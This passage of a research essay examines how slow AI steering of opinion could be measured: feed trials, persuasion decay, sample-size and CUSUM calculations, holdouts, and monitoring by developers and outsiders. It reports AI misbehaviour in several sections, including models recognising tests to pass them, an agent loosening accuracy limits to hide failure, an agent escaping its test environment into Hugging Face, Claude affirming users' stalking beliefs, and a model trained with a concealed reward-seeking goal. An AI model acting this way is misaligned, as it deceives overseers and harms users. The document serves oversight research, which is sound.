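Meta changed one of the two feeds during the three months in which Guess and colleagues compared them. Around the election, it introduced emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, showed that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the comparison group. They argued that the trial had therefore tested an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, and that readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary version protects people from misinformation.

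Guess and colleagues stood by their findings and replied that they had warned that a different algorithm could produce different results. The criticism weakens the comparison of how much misinformation each feed contained. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because opinions barely moved even though the two feeds differed substantially in other ways. But a ranked feed with less misinformation would have made the groups more alike in a way that might matter, and researchers cannot repeat the autumn 2020 experiment without the emergency measures.

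The episode matters to anyone who wants to monitor such systems over years, because an operator can change the system mid-trial, for good reasons, and so change what the trial measures. A dated record of every major change to the ranking would have let readers judge the results properly from the start.

The experiments also changed the feed only for individual participants, so they would have missed any effect on the whole country. Politicians and journalists kept writing for the ranked feed, and participants kept talking to people who used it.

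### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, and their views on the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine became more conservative. Their party allegiance and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

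Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. While it was on, the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and they began to follow conservative activists' accounts. The researchers suggest that this explains the difference, because users still follow those accounts, and so still see them, after returning to the chronological feed.

This is a measured case of indirect influence, and it also casts doubt on what Meta's experiments can reveal. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people, many of whom had used it for years. If its main effects had already happened, and if they are as hard to reverse as those on X, then removing it for three months would show no change, whatever its original effects.

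The study of X makes it less reassuring that people didn't change when algorithmic ranking was switched off. It does not refute Meta's, because the platforms, the years and the ranking systems all differ. One company's feed in 2023 is also thin evidence about feeds in general.

### Attention, fading and repetition

Long-standing evidence supports scepticism about mass persuasion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Contact early in a campaign sometimes worked at first, but the effect faded by election day.

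The American midterm elections of November 2026 are consistent with these findings. The Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million AI-written texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 85 texts, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each conversation had moved a voter by ten points, as in the survey experiments, the average effect across everyone the firm texted would be about 0.12 points. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) also cites Rand's point that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

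Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats beat the polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than his engagement figures, because the advertisements were mostly altered or absurd images and videos, not conversations, and the Republicans might have lost by more without them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports experts' warning that some foreign interference may not have come to light yet.

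Campaign texts fail because people pay them little attention, but people open assistants and feeds themselves, often every day. A sceptic can still argue that everyday use seldom persuades people, and the results of Kalla's eight-week trial support this. Someone who expects small effects to accumulate can reply that eight weeks is too short to show what happens over ten years. If every later eight-week period added another 0.034 SD and none of it faded, the total after a year would be about 0.2 SD. Kalla's trial did not test whether later periods would add as much or whether the effects would last, and the fading in the single-conversation studies is evidence that they would not last.

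A television experiment hints at what happens when exposure continues. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month in 2020. The viewers' knowledge of current events and some of their opinions changed, but two months later most had gone back to Fox News and the changes had largely disappeared.

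People who use the same assistant for years would have no such return to their old habits. The pattern from television suggests that they would keep whatever shift the assistant caused, but not that the shift would continue to grow. Testing whether it would grow requires measuring the same people many times while they are still using the assistant, not just giving them a questionnaire at the beginning and end.

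## Why slow steering is hard to detect

Researchers who want to follow people for years first have to recruit enough of them. Suppose they randomly split people into two equal groups, one with the system and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive if the system has no effect. Then

people needed per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

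The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because both groups' averages vary by chance, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure everyone before the trial, because they can then adjust for differences that already existed. If the earlier and final measurements have a correlation of r, researchers need 1 − r² times as many people.

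| Effect | No earlier measurement | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 per group | 1,180 | 300 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 10,200 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 118,000 | 30,000 |

The middle row shows the effect that Kalla measured after eight weeks of covert persuasion, with about 1,050 people in each group. A study with groups of that size can reliably detect an effect as small as 0.12 SD, or 0.053 SD if the correlation is 0.9.

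Asking several questions about the same subject raises the correlation between earlier and later measurements, since some of the noise in individual answers cancels out. But the correlation falls as the measurements get further apart in time. People's opinions at 15 are a poor guide to their opinions at 40, so earlier measurements help much less in a study that lasts a generation.

Long trials also lose participants. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 3,739 answered the final survey. The five alternative rankings together reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. By the formula above, detecting an effect that small would require about 21,500 people per group without earlier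 measurements. The researchers analysed 9,386 people in total, but they had measured them beforehand and pooled the five rankings. They found no significant differences between the people who dropped out and those who stayed, which is reassuring, but the same might not be true of a ten-year trial.

Outsiders have to recruit and pay participants. The project's announcement, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), put this cost at about $50,000 for each ranking, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a planned 1,500 people per ranking over four months. At that price, two groups of 157,000 would cost more than $10 million for four months. A large platform can assign a million users to a trial at little extra cost, but it usually records what they click and would still have to survey them to learn what they believe.

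### Pushes that fade and pushes that last

Even with enough people, researchers can't predict the long-run effect of a repeated push unless they know how fast each push fades. Suppose a system moves opinion by 0.01 SD every week, and people keep a share s of the accumulated shift from one week to the next. The total after n weeks is

0.01 × (1 − sⁿ) ÷ (1 − s)

| Share kept each week | After 8 weeks | After a year | Long-run limit |
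|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.042 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 90% | 0.057 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 99% | 0.077 SD | 0.41 SD | 1.0 SD |

If people keep 99% of the shift from week to week instead of 90%, the eventual shift is ten times as large, but the difference after eight weeks is only 0.02 SD. Researchers would need about 38,000 people per group to distinguish the two retention rates reliably, even if they already knew the size of the weekly push. In practice they don't know it. A push of 0.0136 SD a week with 90% kept would produce the same 0.077 SD shift after eight weeks as the 99% case, but would then level off below 0.14 SD.

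Waiting a year makes the difference much easier to detect. By then, people who keep 90% of the influence each week and people who keep 99% would differ by about 0.3 SD, which researchers could detect with fewer than 200 people per group. A faster method is to take the system away after eight weeks and measure everyone again eight weeks later. People who keep 90% would have 0.025 SD left, compared with 0.071 SD for those who keep 99%, and about 7,200 people per group would be enough to detect this if researchers knew the size of the push. This method's weakness is that influence may fade at a different rate once people stop using the system.

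Follow-up studies differ on whether and how fast AI influence fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which means people kept about 80% of it each week if it faded at a constant rate. According to Vanguard, about a third remained after a month in American experiments, which implies a slightly lower weekly figure. Costello and colleagues found that their reduction in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, talking through someone's dilemma with a chatbot shifted people's values towards personal concerns only temporarily. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues found that the shift in moral judgments had grown after 14 to 16 days, but they caution that this is too short to show the full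 course of the change.

Fading may also slow down or stop. If a tenth of each weekly push of 0.01 SD never faded, the permanent part would add up to only 0.008 SD after eight weeks but 0.52 SD after ten years. A study with one follow-up couldn't reveal this permanent part. A few researchers have begun to measure the same people repeatedly. In the *Talk2AI* dataset (2026), people discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same randomly assigned model over four weeks.

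Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect in their six-month trial had already levelled off, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a platform change. But how quickly users change their habits on a site is weak evidence of how quickly their attitudes settle.

### Estimating late effects from early ones

Companies have the same problem with ordinary product changes. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that users may respond strongly to a feature because it is new, or weakly until they have learned to use it. A short test therefore overestimates some long-run effects and underestimates others. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment, with about 300,000 users per group, in which a page announcing changes to an application reduced views of the regular page. The effect shrank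 quickly and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week.

Analysts therefore often estimate a late effect from early measurements, known as *surrogates*. They use past data to learn how people's behaviour in the first weeks relates to their behaviour months later, then apply that relationship to a new trial. This works only if the early measurements capture every way the change being tested affects the later outcome, and if the relationship in the past data still holds.

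Both assumptions easily fail when people keep using a system, because it continues to affect them after the early measurements end. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports violations of both in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. It proposes predicting a new experiment's late effect from the late effects of past experiments with similar early effects. Huang and colleagues instead estimate step by step how the continuing change will alter users' behaviour. In two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, their method had on average 59.8% less bias than two simple ways of extending the early results.

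These methods could well improve estimates of effects over a few months. Hartog and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict effects on day 55. To use the same approach to predict effects on people's values after 20 years, researchers would need a collection of completed 20-year experiments with AI systems, and none exists.

### When nearly everyone uses the system

A trial also needs people who go without the system, and they become scarcer as it spreads. If 95% of twenty-year-olds use an assistant, the remaining 5% probably differ from the rest in income, religion or temperament, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead.

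Researchers could pay a random group of users to stop using the assistant, but many might switch to a rival with similar tendencies. If 80% of the comparison group received the same influence elsewhere, the researchers would measure only a fifth of the effect and need 25 times as many people to detect it. For a true effect of 0.034 SD, that would be about 340,000 people per group. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recruiting the comparison group and recording its opinions before the system becomes common.

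AI assistants can influence people who never use them, through the people who do. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports on a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which language models rewrote people's social media posts on contested topics. The models consistently shifted the position a post expressed, even when told to preserve its meaning. Models from different companies shifted posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations based on network data from X and Facebook, these small edits could gradually move the opinions of whole communities.

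The effect on opinion comes from a simulation, so it is uncertain how far real readers would move. A trial that compares individuals would underestimate the effect, because anyone in the comparison group who reads social media would see the edited posts too. Stray and colleagues could not measure such wider effects either, but they expect a ranking to have more influence when a platform applies it to everyone.

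Assigning whole towns instead of individuals keeps more of this influence inside each group, although national television and social media would still carry it from one town to another. If 1% of the variation in an attitude lies between towns and researchers survey 1,000 people in each, they would need about 150 towns per group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. Surveying more people in each town would hardly help, because even with unlimited interviews they would need about 136 towns per group.

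### Other trends, new models and many outcomes

Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and towards the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year on a 100-point scale for four decades. If a feed added another 0.1 points a year, an observer without a comparison group would see a rise of 0.7 and would need a very accurate estimate of the rise without the feed to identify the feed's effect. Stray and colleagues could detect a reduction of 1.5 points during an election because their comparison group lived through the same election.

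Companies also keep replacing the system under study. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users three days after completing its release, so a yearly survey could easily miss the update's effect. Over ten years, participants might use dozens of models, and researchers would measure their combined effect. A dated record of changes lets researchers check whether opinion moved after a particular update. They could also keep a random group of users on an old version, but those users would miss improvements, and the researchers would eventually be studying a product nobody else used.

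Influence could appear in any of thousands of opinions and habits. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would lower the threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%. The researchers report that the reduction in hostility was significant at the 5% level, which doesn't show that it would pass the stricter test.

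Correcting for tests of many outcomes requires fewer extra people than one might expect. For the same power, testing ten outcomes requires about 1.7 times as many people as testing one, and testing a thousand requires about three times as many. Outcomes that nobody thought to measure are harder to deal with. For example, researchers would not have learned from a questionnaire about politics that children no longer knew what to do with a beetroot. Researchers could also collect shopping records, diaries or school essays, so that others can look for changes nobody expected.

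### Watching for a change

Instead of waiting for the end of a trial, researchers can ask the same question every week and look for a lasting change in the answers. The *cumulative sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would not stand out individually:

new sum = previous sum + this week's deviation − 0.5, or 0 if the result is negative

Analysts measure how far each weekly average is from a fixed starting value in *standard errors*, the usual size of the chance error in such an average. With 1,000 new respondents each week, one standard error is about 0.032 SD. The analysts subtract 0.5 from each week's deviation, add the result to a running sum, and investigate when the sum passes a chosen threshold. Deviations of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 in successive weeks would be unremarkable separately, but they bring the sum to 0.7, 1.1 and then 2.0.

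A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table shows the averages for a lasting rise of one standard error, about the size of Kalla's eight-week effect.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10.4 weeks |

If analysts instead raised an alarm whenever a single week's average was three standard errors too high, they would have a false alarm about once every 14 years but would take an average of 44 weeks to detect the same rise. The cumulative sum test is much better suited to detecting slow change.

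If they followed 100 unrelated questions with a threshold of 5, they would have a false alarm about every nine weeks. Raising the threshold to about 9.6 would bring the interval between false alarms back to 18 years and roughly double the detection delay, to between 19 and 20 weeks, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

Real opinion also rises and falls with the news, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest. And an alarm doesn't show why opinion changed. If the analysts also survey a group without the system, they can apply the test to the difference between the groups, which removes trends that affect both equally. They would then need 2,000 respondents a week in each group for the same precision.

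Analysts can also hide a slow change by repeatedly updating the baseline. Suppose opinion drifts by 0.001 SD a week. If analysts compare each survey with the one four weeks earlier, the expected difference is always 0.004 SD, about an eighth of a standard error. If they use a fixed baseline instead, the expected difference grows to 0.052 SD after a year and 0.52 SD after ten years.

Human judges can drift in the same way. Suppose a panel rates whether an assistant's answers about history are neutral. If the assistant and the panel both become more conservative over ten years, the panel may keep rating the answers as neutral. Researchers can check for this by asking new panels to rate a set of old answers again. A change in the ratings suggests that the judges' standard has moved, but the ratings could also change because words have acquired new meanings.

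### Staggered release and holdout groups

A company could create comparison groups by releasing a system in different towns or countries at different times, in random order. Researchers would then compare places that already had the system with places that didn't have it yet. This would help separate the system's influence from national trends, because an election, for example, would affect both groups.

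The comparison ends when the last place receives the system. If the longest wait is two years, researchers can directly measure at most two years of influence. To measure ten years, they would need some places to wait ten years, and rival companies could offer people there a similar system in the meantime.

A *holdout group*, made up of people kept off a system or feature for a long time so that researchers can compare others with them, can be much smaller. Because the group with the system can be huge, the holdout needs only about half as many people as the earlier formula gives. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD would take 78,500 people, or about one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. If only 22% answered the final survey, as in Stray and colleagues' trial, the company would have to start with about 360,000.

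The main ethical concern is for the people in the holdout, who could lose years of help if an assistant improves children's learning. If the assistant is harmful, the company has protected only the holdout and exposed everyone else. Medical researchers often stop a trial early when one treatment proves clearly better. With slow steering, clear evidence might not appear for years, and people may never agree on whether a change in values is an improvement.

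Consent creates another difficulty. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends *dynamic consent* for long studies, which lets participants reconsider as the study goes on. This is fairer than relying for ten years on a form that someone signed at 18. But each new request gives people a chance to leave, and those who remain may be less typical of the population. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

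Participants would lose less if researchers withheld one feature, such as an assistant's memory of earlier conversations, instead of the whole assistant, so fewer would leave for a competitor. Researchers could still learn whether that feature increases slow influence. This seems the most practical kind of long holdout, although it can't measure the influence of the assistant as a whole.

### Tests before release

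Slow effects are hard to find before release, so companies end up experimenting on the public. Huang and colleagues say that tests of product changes typically last several days or weeks, because longer ones tie up users and delay other improvements. A company that tested an assistant for ten years would release a model that was ten years out of date. A small group of testers also couldn't produce effects that depend on a whole population's habits, such as greengrocers closing or a generation of children growing up on meal kits.

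Most safety tests also examine one conversation at a time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. If this happens in a single conversation, the user may just be curious about the subject, but if it is spread over ten weekly conversations, they may be in serious trouble. The amount of text can be similar in both cases, so a tester who ignores the dates would miss the difference.

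Developers can have language models play users and simulate years of conversation in an afternoon, without putting anyone at risk. But the scenarios tend to become unrealistic as they get longer, according to Mitchell and colleagues, and simulated users can't reveal risks that are absent from their training data. Simulations are better for finding out whether a system has an incentive to change people than for estimating how much real people would change.

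A capable system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system could learn from its training to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Test accounts often have no history, and test questions can look artificial, so either could reveal a test. If a system had a goal that its developers would reject, behaving well whenever it recognised a test would help it get released.

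A system can also behave differently with different users without any attempt to fool testers. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful urges only in the 2% of simulated users who were gullible, so an examiner who posed as an ordinary user would have found nothing wrong. Developers are less likely to miss such behaviour if they test with realistic account histories and many kinds of user, then check whether the system behaves the same way after release.

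## Monitoring by developers and by outsiders

After release, a developer has the fullest record of what its system tells people, including conversations, ratings and logs of agents' actions, but it rarely knows how its users' beliefs and habits changed afterwards. Outsiders see little of this record, but they can question the system themselves, compare it with its rivals and survey people who don't use it.

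### A week of Claude conversations

In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions go against those values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her to put the economy first when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could write her a letter to the council that misstates her position.

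This definition leaves out much of what slow change might involve. Losing a skill doesn't count unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so the researchers don't consider people disempowered if they use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Children who can't cook a beetroot probably wouldn't count either. The definition might also leave out cases where an assistant gradually changes someone's values, since that person could then act in perfect agreement with the new ones.

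Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she did next, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that tells a user whether her partner is a good person has this potential, even if she would have reached the same verdict herself. The researchers separately counted signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her.

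Language models did most of the reading to protect privacy, using an Anthropic tool called Clio. A small model first discarded conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might make matters worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. The model then described the relevant behaviour in each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without long quotations. The researchers worked from the percentages and summaries.

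Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of human judgments. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The small model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
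| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | 0.01% to 0.076% each |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

Each severe form of potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common form would still occur about 76,000 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations, if the rate were the same.

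The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so an assistant that fewer programmers used could have a much higher overall rate without behaving any worse. For this reason, comparisons between companies should be made subject by subject.

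In some of the severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of messages that they were right to believe people were stalking them or conspiring against them. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives that users sent unchanged. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back. Users who regretted sending a message sometimes said it hadn't sounded like them. Most of those who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so a monitor who relied on complaints would miss them.

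### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief also received above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average where a user had acted against their own values, but the researchers had often identified those cases by the user's regret.

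These ratings would be a risky training signal, so the researchers also tested a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people will prefer and provides a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so Anthropic's usual training signal neither favoured such answers much nor discouraged them.

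Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated to study change over the previous year. The share with moderate or severe potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

They could not establish why the rate rose. Conversations about risky subjects became more common, which could raise the overall rate, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic also released two new models in May. A new model on its own should have caused a sudden jump, but the increase continued for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

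A change in who rates conversations could also produce such a rise. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, and 300 of them (3%) are potentially disempowering. If a better model then makes fewer coding mistakes, and users submit 4,000 fewer complaints about them, the same 300 conversations make up 5% of the remaining 6,000. The trend would look alarming even though the number of potentially disempowering conversations hadn't changed.

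The study examined each conversation separately, which is its main weakness for detecting slow steering. A model rating 500 conversations one by one would probably mark each as harmless, even if all of them gave users slightly cautious financial advice. The study also covered only one company's assistant and had no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude caused anyone's beliefs or actions. It is still the best published evidence of how often such conversations occur, and other companies could repeat it because the researchers released their rating instructions.

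### Agents' actions as a sequence

An AI agent can leave a log of every file it opens, message it sends and setting it changes. Reviewers who read the log as a sequence can find problems that no single entry would reveal. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could complete the task by loosening an accuracy limit so that the program finishes, but this would hide evidence that the simulation was wrong.

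If the agent loosens the limit by 5% at a time and a reviewer approves any change below 10%, the limit will be 4.3 times as loose after 30 changes. A reviewer who compared each new limit with the original would have stopped the agent at the second change. Comparing opinion surveys with a fixed baseline likewise reveals gradual shifts that comparing each survey with the previous one can miss.

The volume of actions makes this kind of review difficult. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them.

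Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and a second copy of the same model could easily miss whatever the first one missed. DeBardeleben recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. Reviewers can also be slow to look. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but that OpenAI didn't discover this until mid-August.

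Slow changes across a population are harder to detect than a break-in, which has a date and a victim. If an agent does people's shopping, its log contains thousands of ordinary orders, and the company would have to look for a pattern across many customers and several years. The log would show that orders had moved from fresh vegetables to meal kits, but not that the greengrocer had closed or that children who never used the agent had changed what they ate.

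### Looking for hidden objectives

Developers can also examine the model itself for goals they never meant to give it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams of investigators to find it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score chatbots' answers. One supposed flaw was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it began exploiting others it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores, and the researchers trained it further not to admit this.

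Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, as well as question it, found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. Results from four teams are weak evidence about how much each kind of access helps, but outsiders who question a commercial chatbot are in much the same position as the fourth team.

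The investigators also had a model that certainly had a hidden goal. In a real case, they would have to decide when to stop looking, and finding nothing could mean either that the model had no hidden goal or that they had missed one.

These tests would be most useful against a long-term planning agent that concealed its aims. They would help less with an assistant trained to retain users, whose objective is written in the company's documents. Such an assistant could push millions of people towards caution without having a hidden goal to do so.

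### The same questions every week

Outsiders can observe changes in a system's answers without the company's help, if they start early enough. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, propose a form of *longitudinal monitoring* in which researchers ask language models the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Companies change models and their instructions, sometimes without telling anyone, and researchers can't go back and question an earlier version.

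Metaxa and Engler recommend asking a model the same question 15 to 25 times because its answers may vary. If a model refuses a question 30% of the time, the rate measured from 20 attempts will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance, so a monitor would detect only a large change on that question. With 20 attempts on each of 421 topics, the error in the average rate falls to about half a point.

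Metaxa's own team runs a system of this size. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records refusals. It always uses the same version of each page, so a change in refusals can't come from a change in the text. The system starts a round every two weeks, and each round takes about ten days.

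The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages on average. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. Other changes came without an announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication in early September, while the Texas legislature was passing a law on the subject, and that its refusals returned to normal a week later.

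Neither coincidence shows that OpenAI was reacting to events. With hundreds of topics, a few will jump at a suggestive moment by chance. Refusals can also have ordinary causes, such as the length of the text, which GPT-4.1 gave as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals in the first round. The researchers then began shortening such texts and trying again. Even a model that repeats every page word for word could give slanted answers when it uses its own words.

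For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as how a candidate had voted before 2024, and others were about the campaign itself. If answers to the first kind change, the model has probably changed, whereas changes in answers to the second kind may reflect the news.

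The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. Gradual steering would look roughly like this from outside, though nothing in the data suggests that anyone was steering the models. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy", according to Fortune (2025).

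All the models also gave somewhat different answers to people who mentioned their background, for example by saying they were Democrats. A monitor who asked only neutral questions would miss this.

Election audits that test a chatbot only once can quickly become outdated. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) repeated tests of Microsoft's Copilot and found that its election safeguards applied more evenly across four languages than in the first tests, but less often, only about 30% of the time.

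Cen and colleagues paid $33,482 and received another $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. A full year at the same rate would cost about $145,000. OpenAI's models cost about 0.7 cents per question, so asking about each of 421 topics 20 times would cost under $60 a round for answers of similar length. Detecting a shift of 0.01 SD in people's opinions takes 157,000 people per group. Monitors could therefore notice a change in a system long before they could notice any effect on the public, which seems to me the best argument for this kind of monitoring.

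Monitoring by outsiders also has serious gaps. Cen and colleagues used the interfaces that companies offer to programmers, which can behave differently from the chatbots most people use. Testing the chatbots themselves would have required new accounts every day, because they limited the number of questions and stored earlier ones. Metaxa and Engler add that chatbots increasingly adapt to stored information about each user, which a new account lacks. Companies may also sue or block researchers, so a legal right of access would help. Even a perfect archive of answers would not show whether anyone believed them.

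### Donated histories and rearranged feeds

Users can fill part of this gap through *data donation*, which means downloading their own conversations or viewing histories and giving researchers a copy. A donated history can cover years and several companies' products, so researchers could see whether the advice one person received had gradually changed, which the study of separate Claude conversations could not show. Mitchell and colleagues report that ways to donate anonymised chats are becoming more common.

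People who donate their conversation histories may not be typical users. Suppose 10% of users have become dependent on an assistant, and they are half as likely as other users to donate because their conversations are embarrassing. Only 5.3% of donated histories would come from dependent users. Donors may also delete the most revealing conversations first. Even a complete history doesn't show how its owner would have changed without the assistant.

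Browser extensions can provide that comparison. When a user opens a social media site, the extension reads the posts the platform sends, scores each with a language model or a simpler rule, and rearranges them before they appear on screen. Researchers assign the arrangements at random, as they did in the ten-day trial on X and the six-month trial across three platforms. A similar extension that rearranged search results provided the lower bounds on Google's performative power.

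With a browser extension, outsiders can test a different feed without asking the platform for permission, and the platform can't choose what they publish. But an extension can only rearrange or hide what the platform has already sent. It usually works on desktop and not in phone apps, so participants still see the ordinary feed where people do most of their scrolling. A site redesign can also break the extension halfway through a trial.

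The platform meanwhile keeps learning from participants' clicks. If people who see fewer hostile posts click on fewer of them, the platform may start sending fewer, and the trial then measures the combined effect of the extension and the platform's reaction. This could be useful for studying feedback loops, as long as the researchers save both the original order of posts and the new one.

The same technique might work for assistants. An extension could remove the follow-up questions suggested under an answer, or show half the participants a second opinion from another company's model. It couldn't reproduce the effects of training the assistant on a different objective.

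### Repeated surveys and borrowed words

To learn what a population believes, monitors have to survey people, including those who never use AI. Mitchell and colleagues list questionnaires, already tested by psychologists on large groups, that measure values, loneliness, well-being and dependence on chatbots. They treat these as a starting point and want researchers to find ways to measure the same things from people's conversations with chatbots. Such estimates would need careful checking, since a lonely user may never mention loneliness. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such work has a Western bias, so a measure may not suit other cultures equally well.

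Researchers can follow the same people for years or question new people each time. The choice matters for change across generations. Suppose all adults in a country cook from scratch on 80% of days and never change this habit. Over 25 years, 40% of the adult population is replaced by young people who cook on 30% of days. A survey of the original adults finds no change at all. A survey of new people finds that the average has fallen to

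0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

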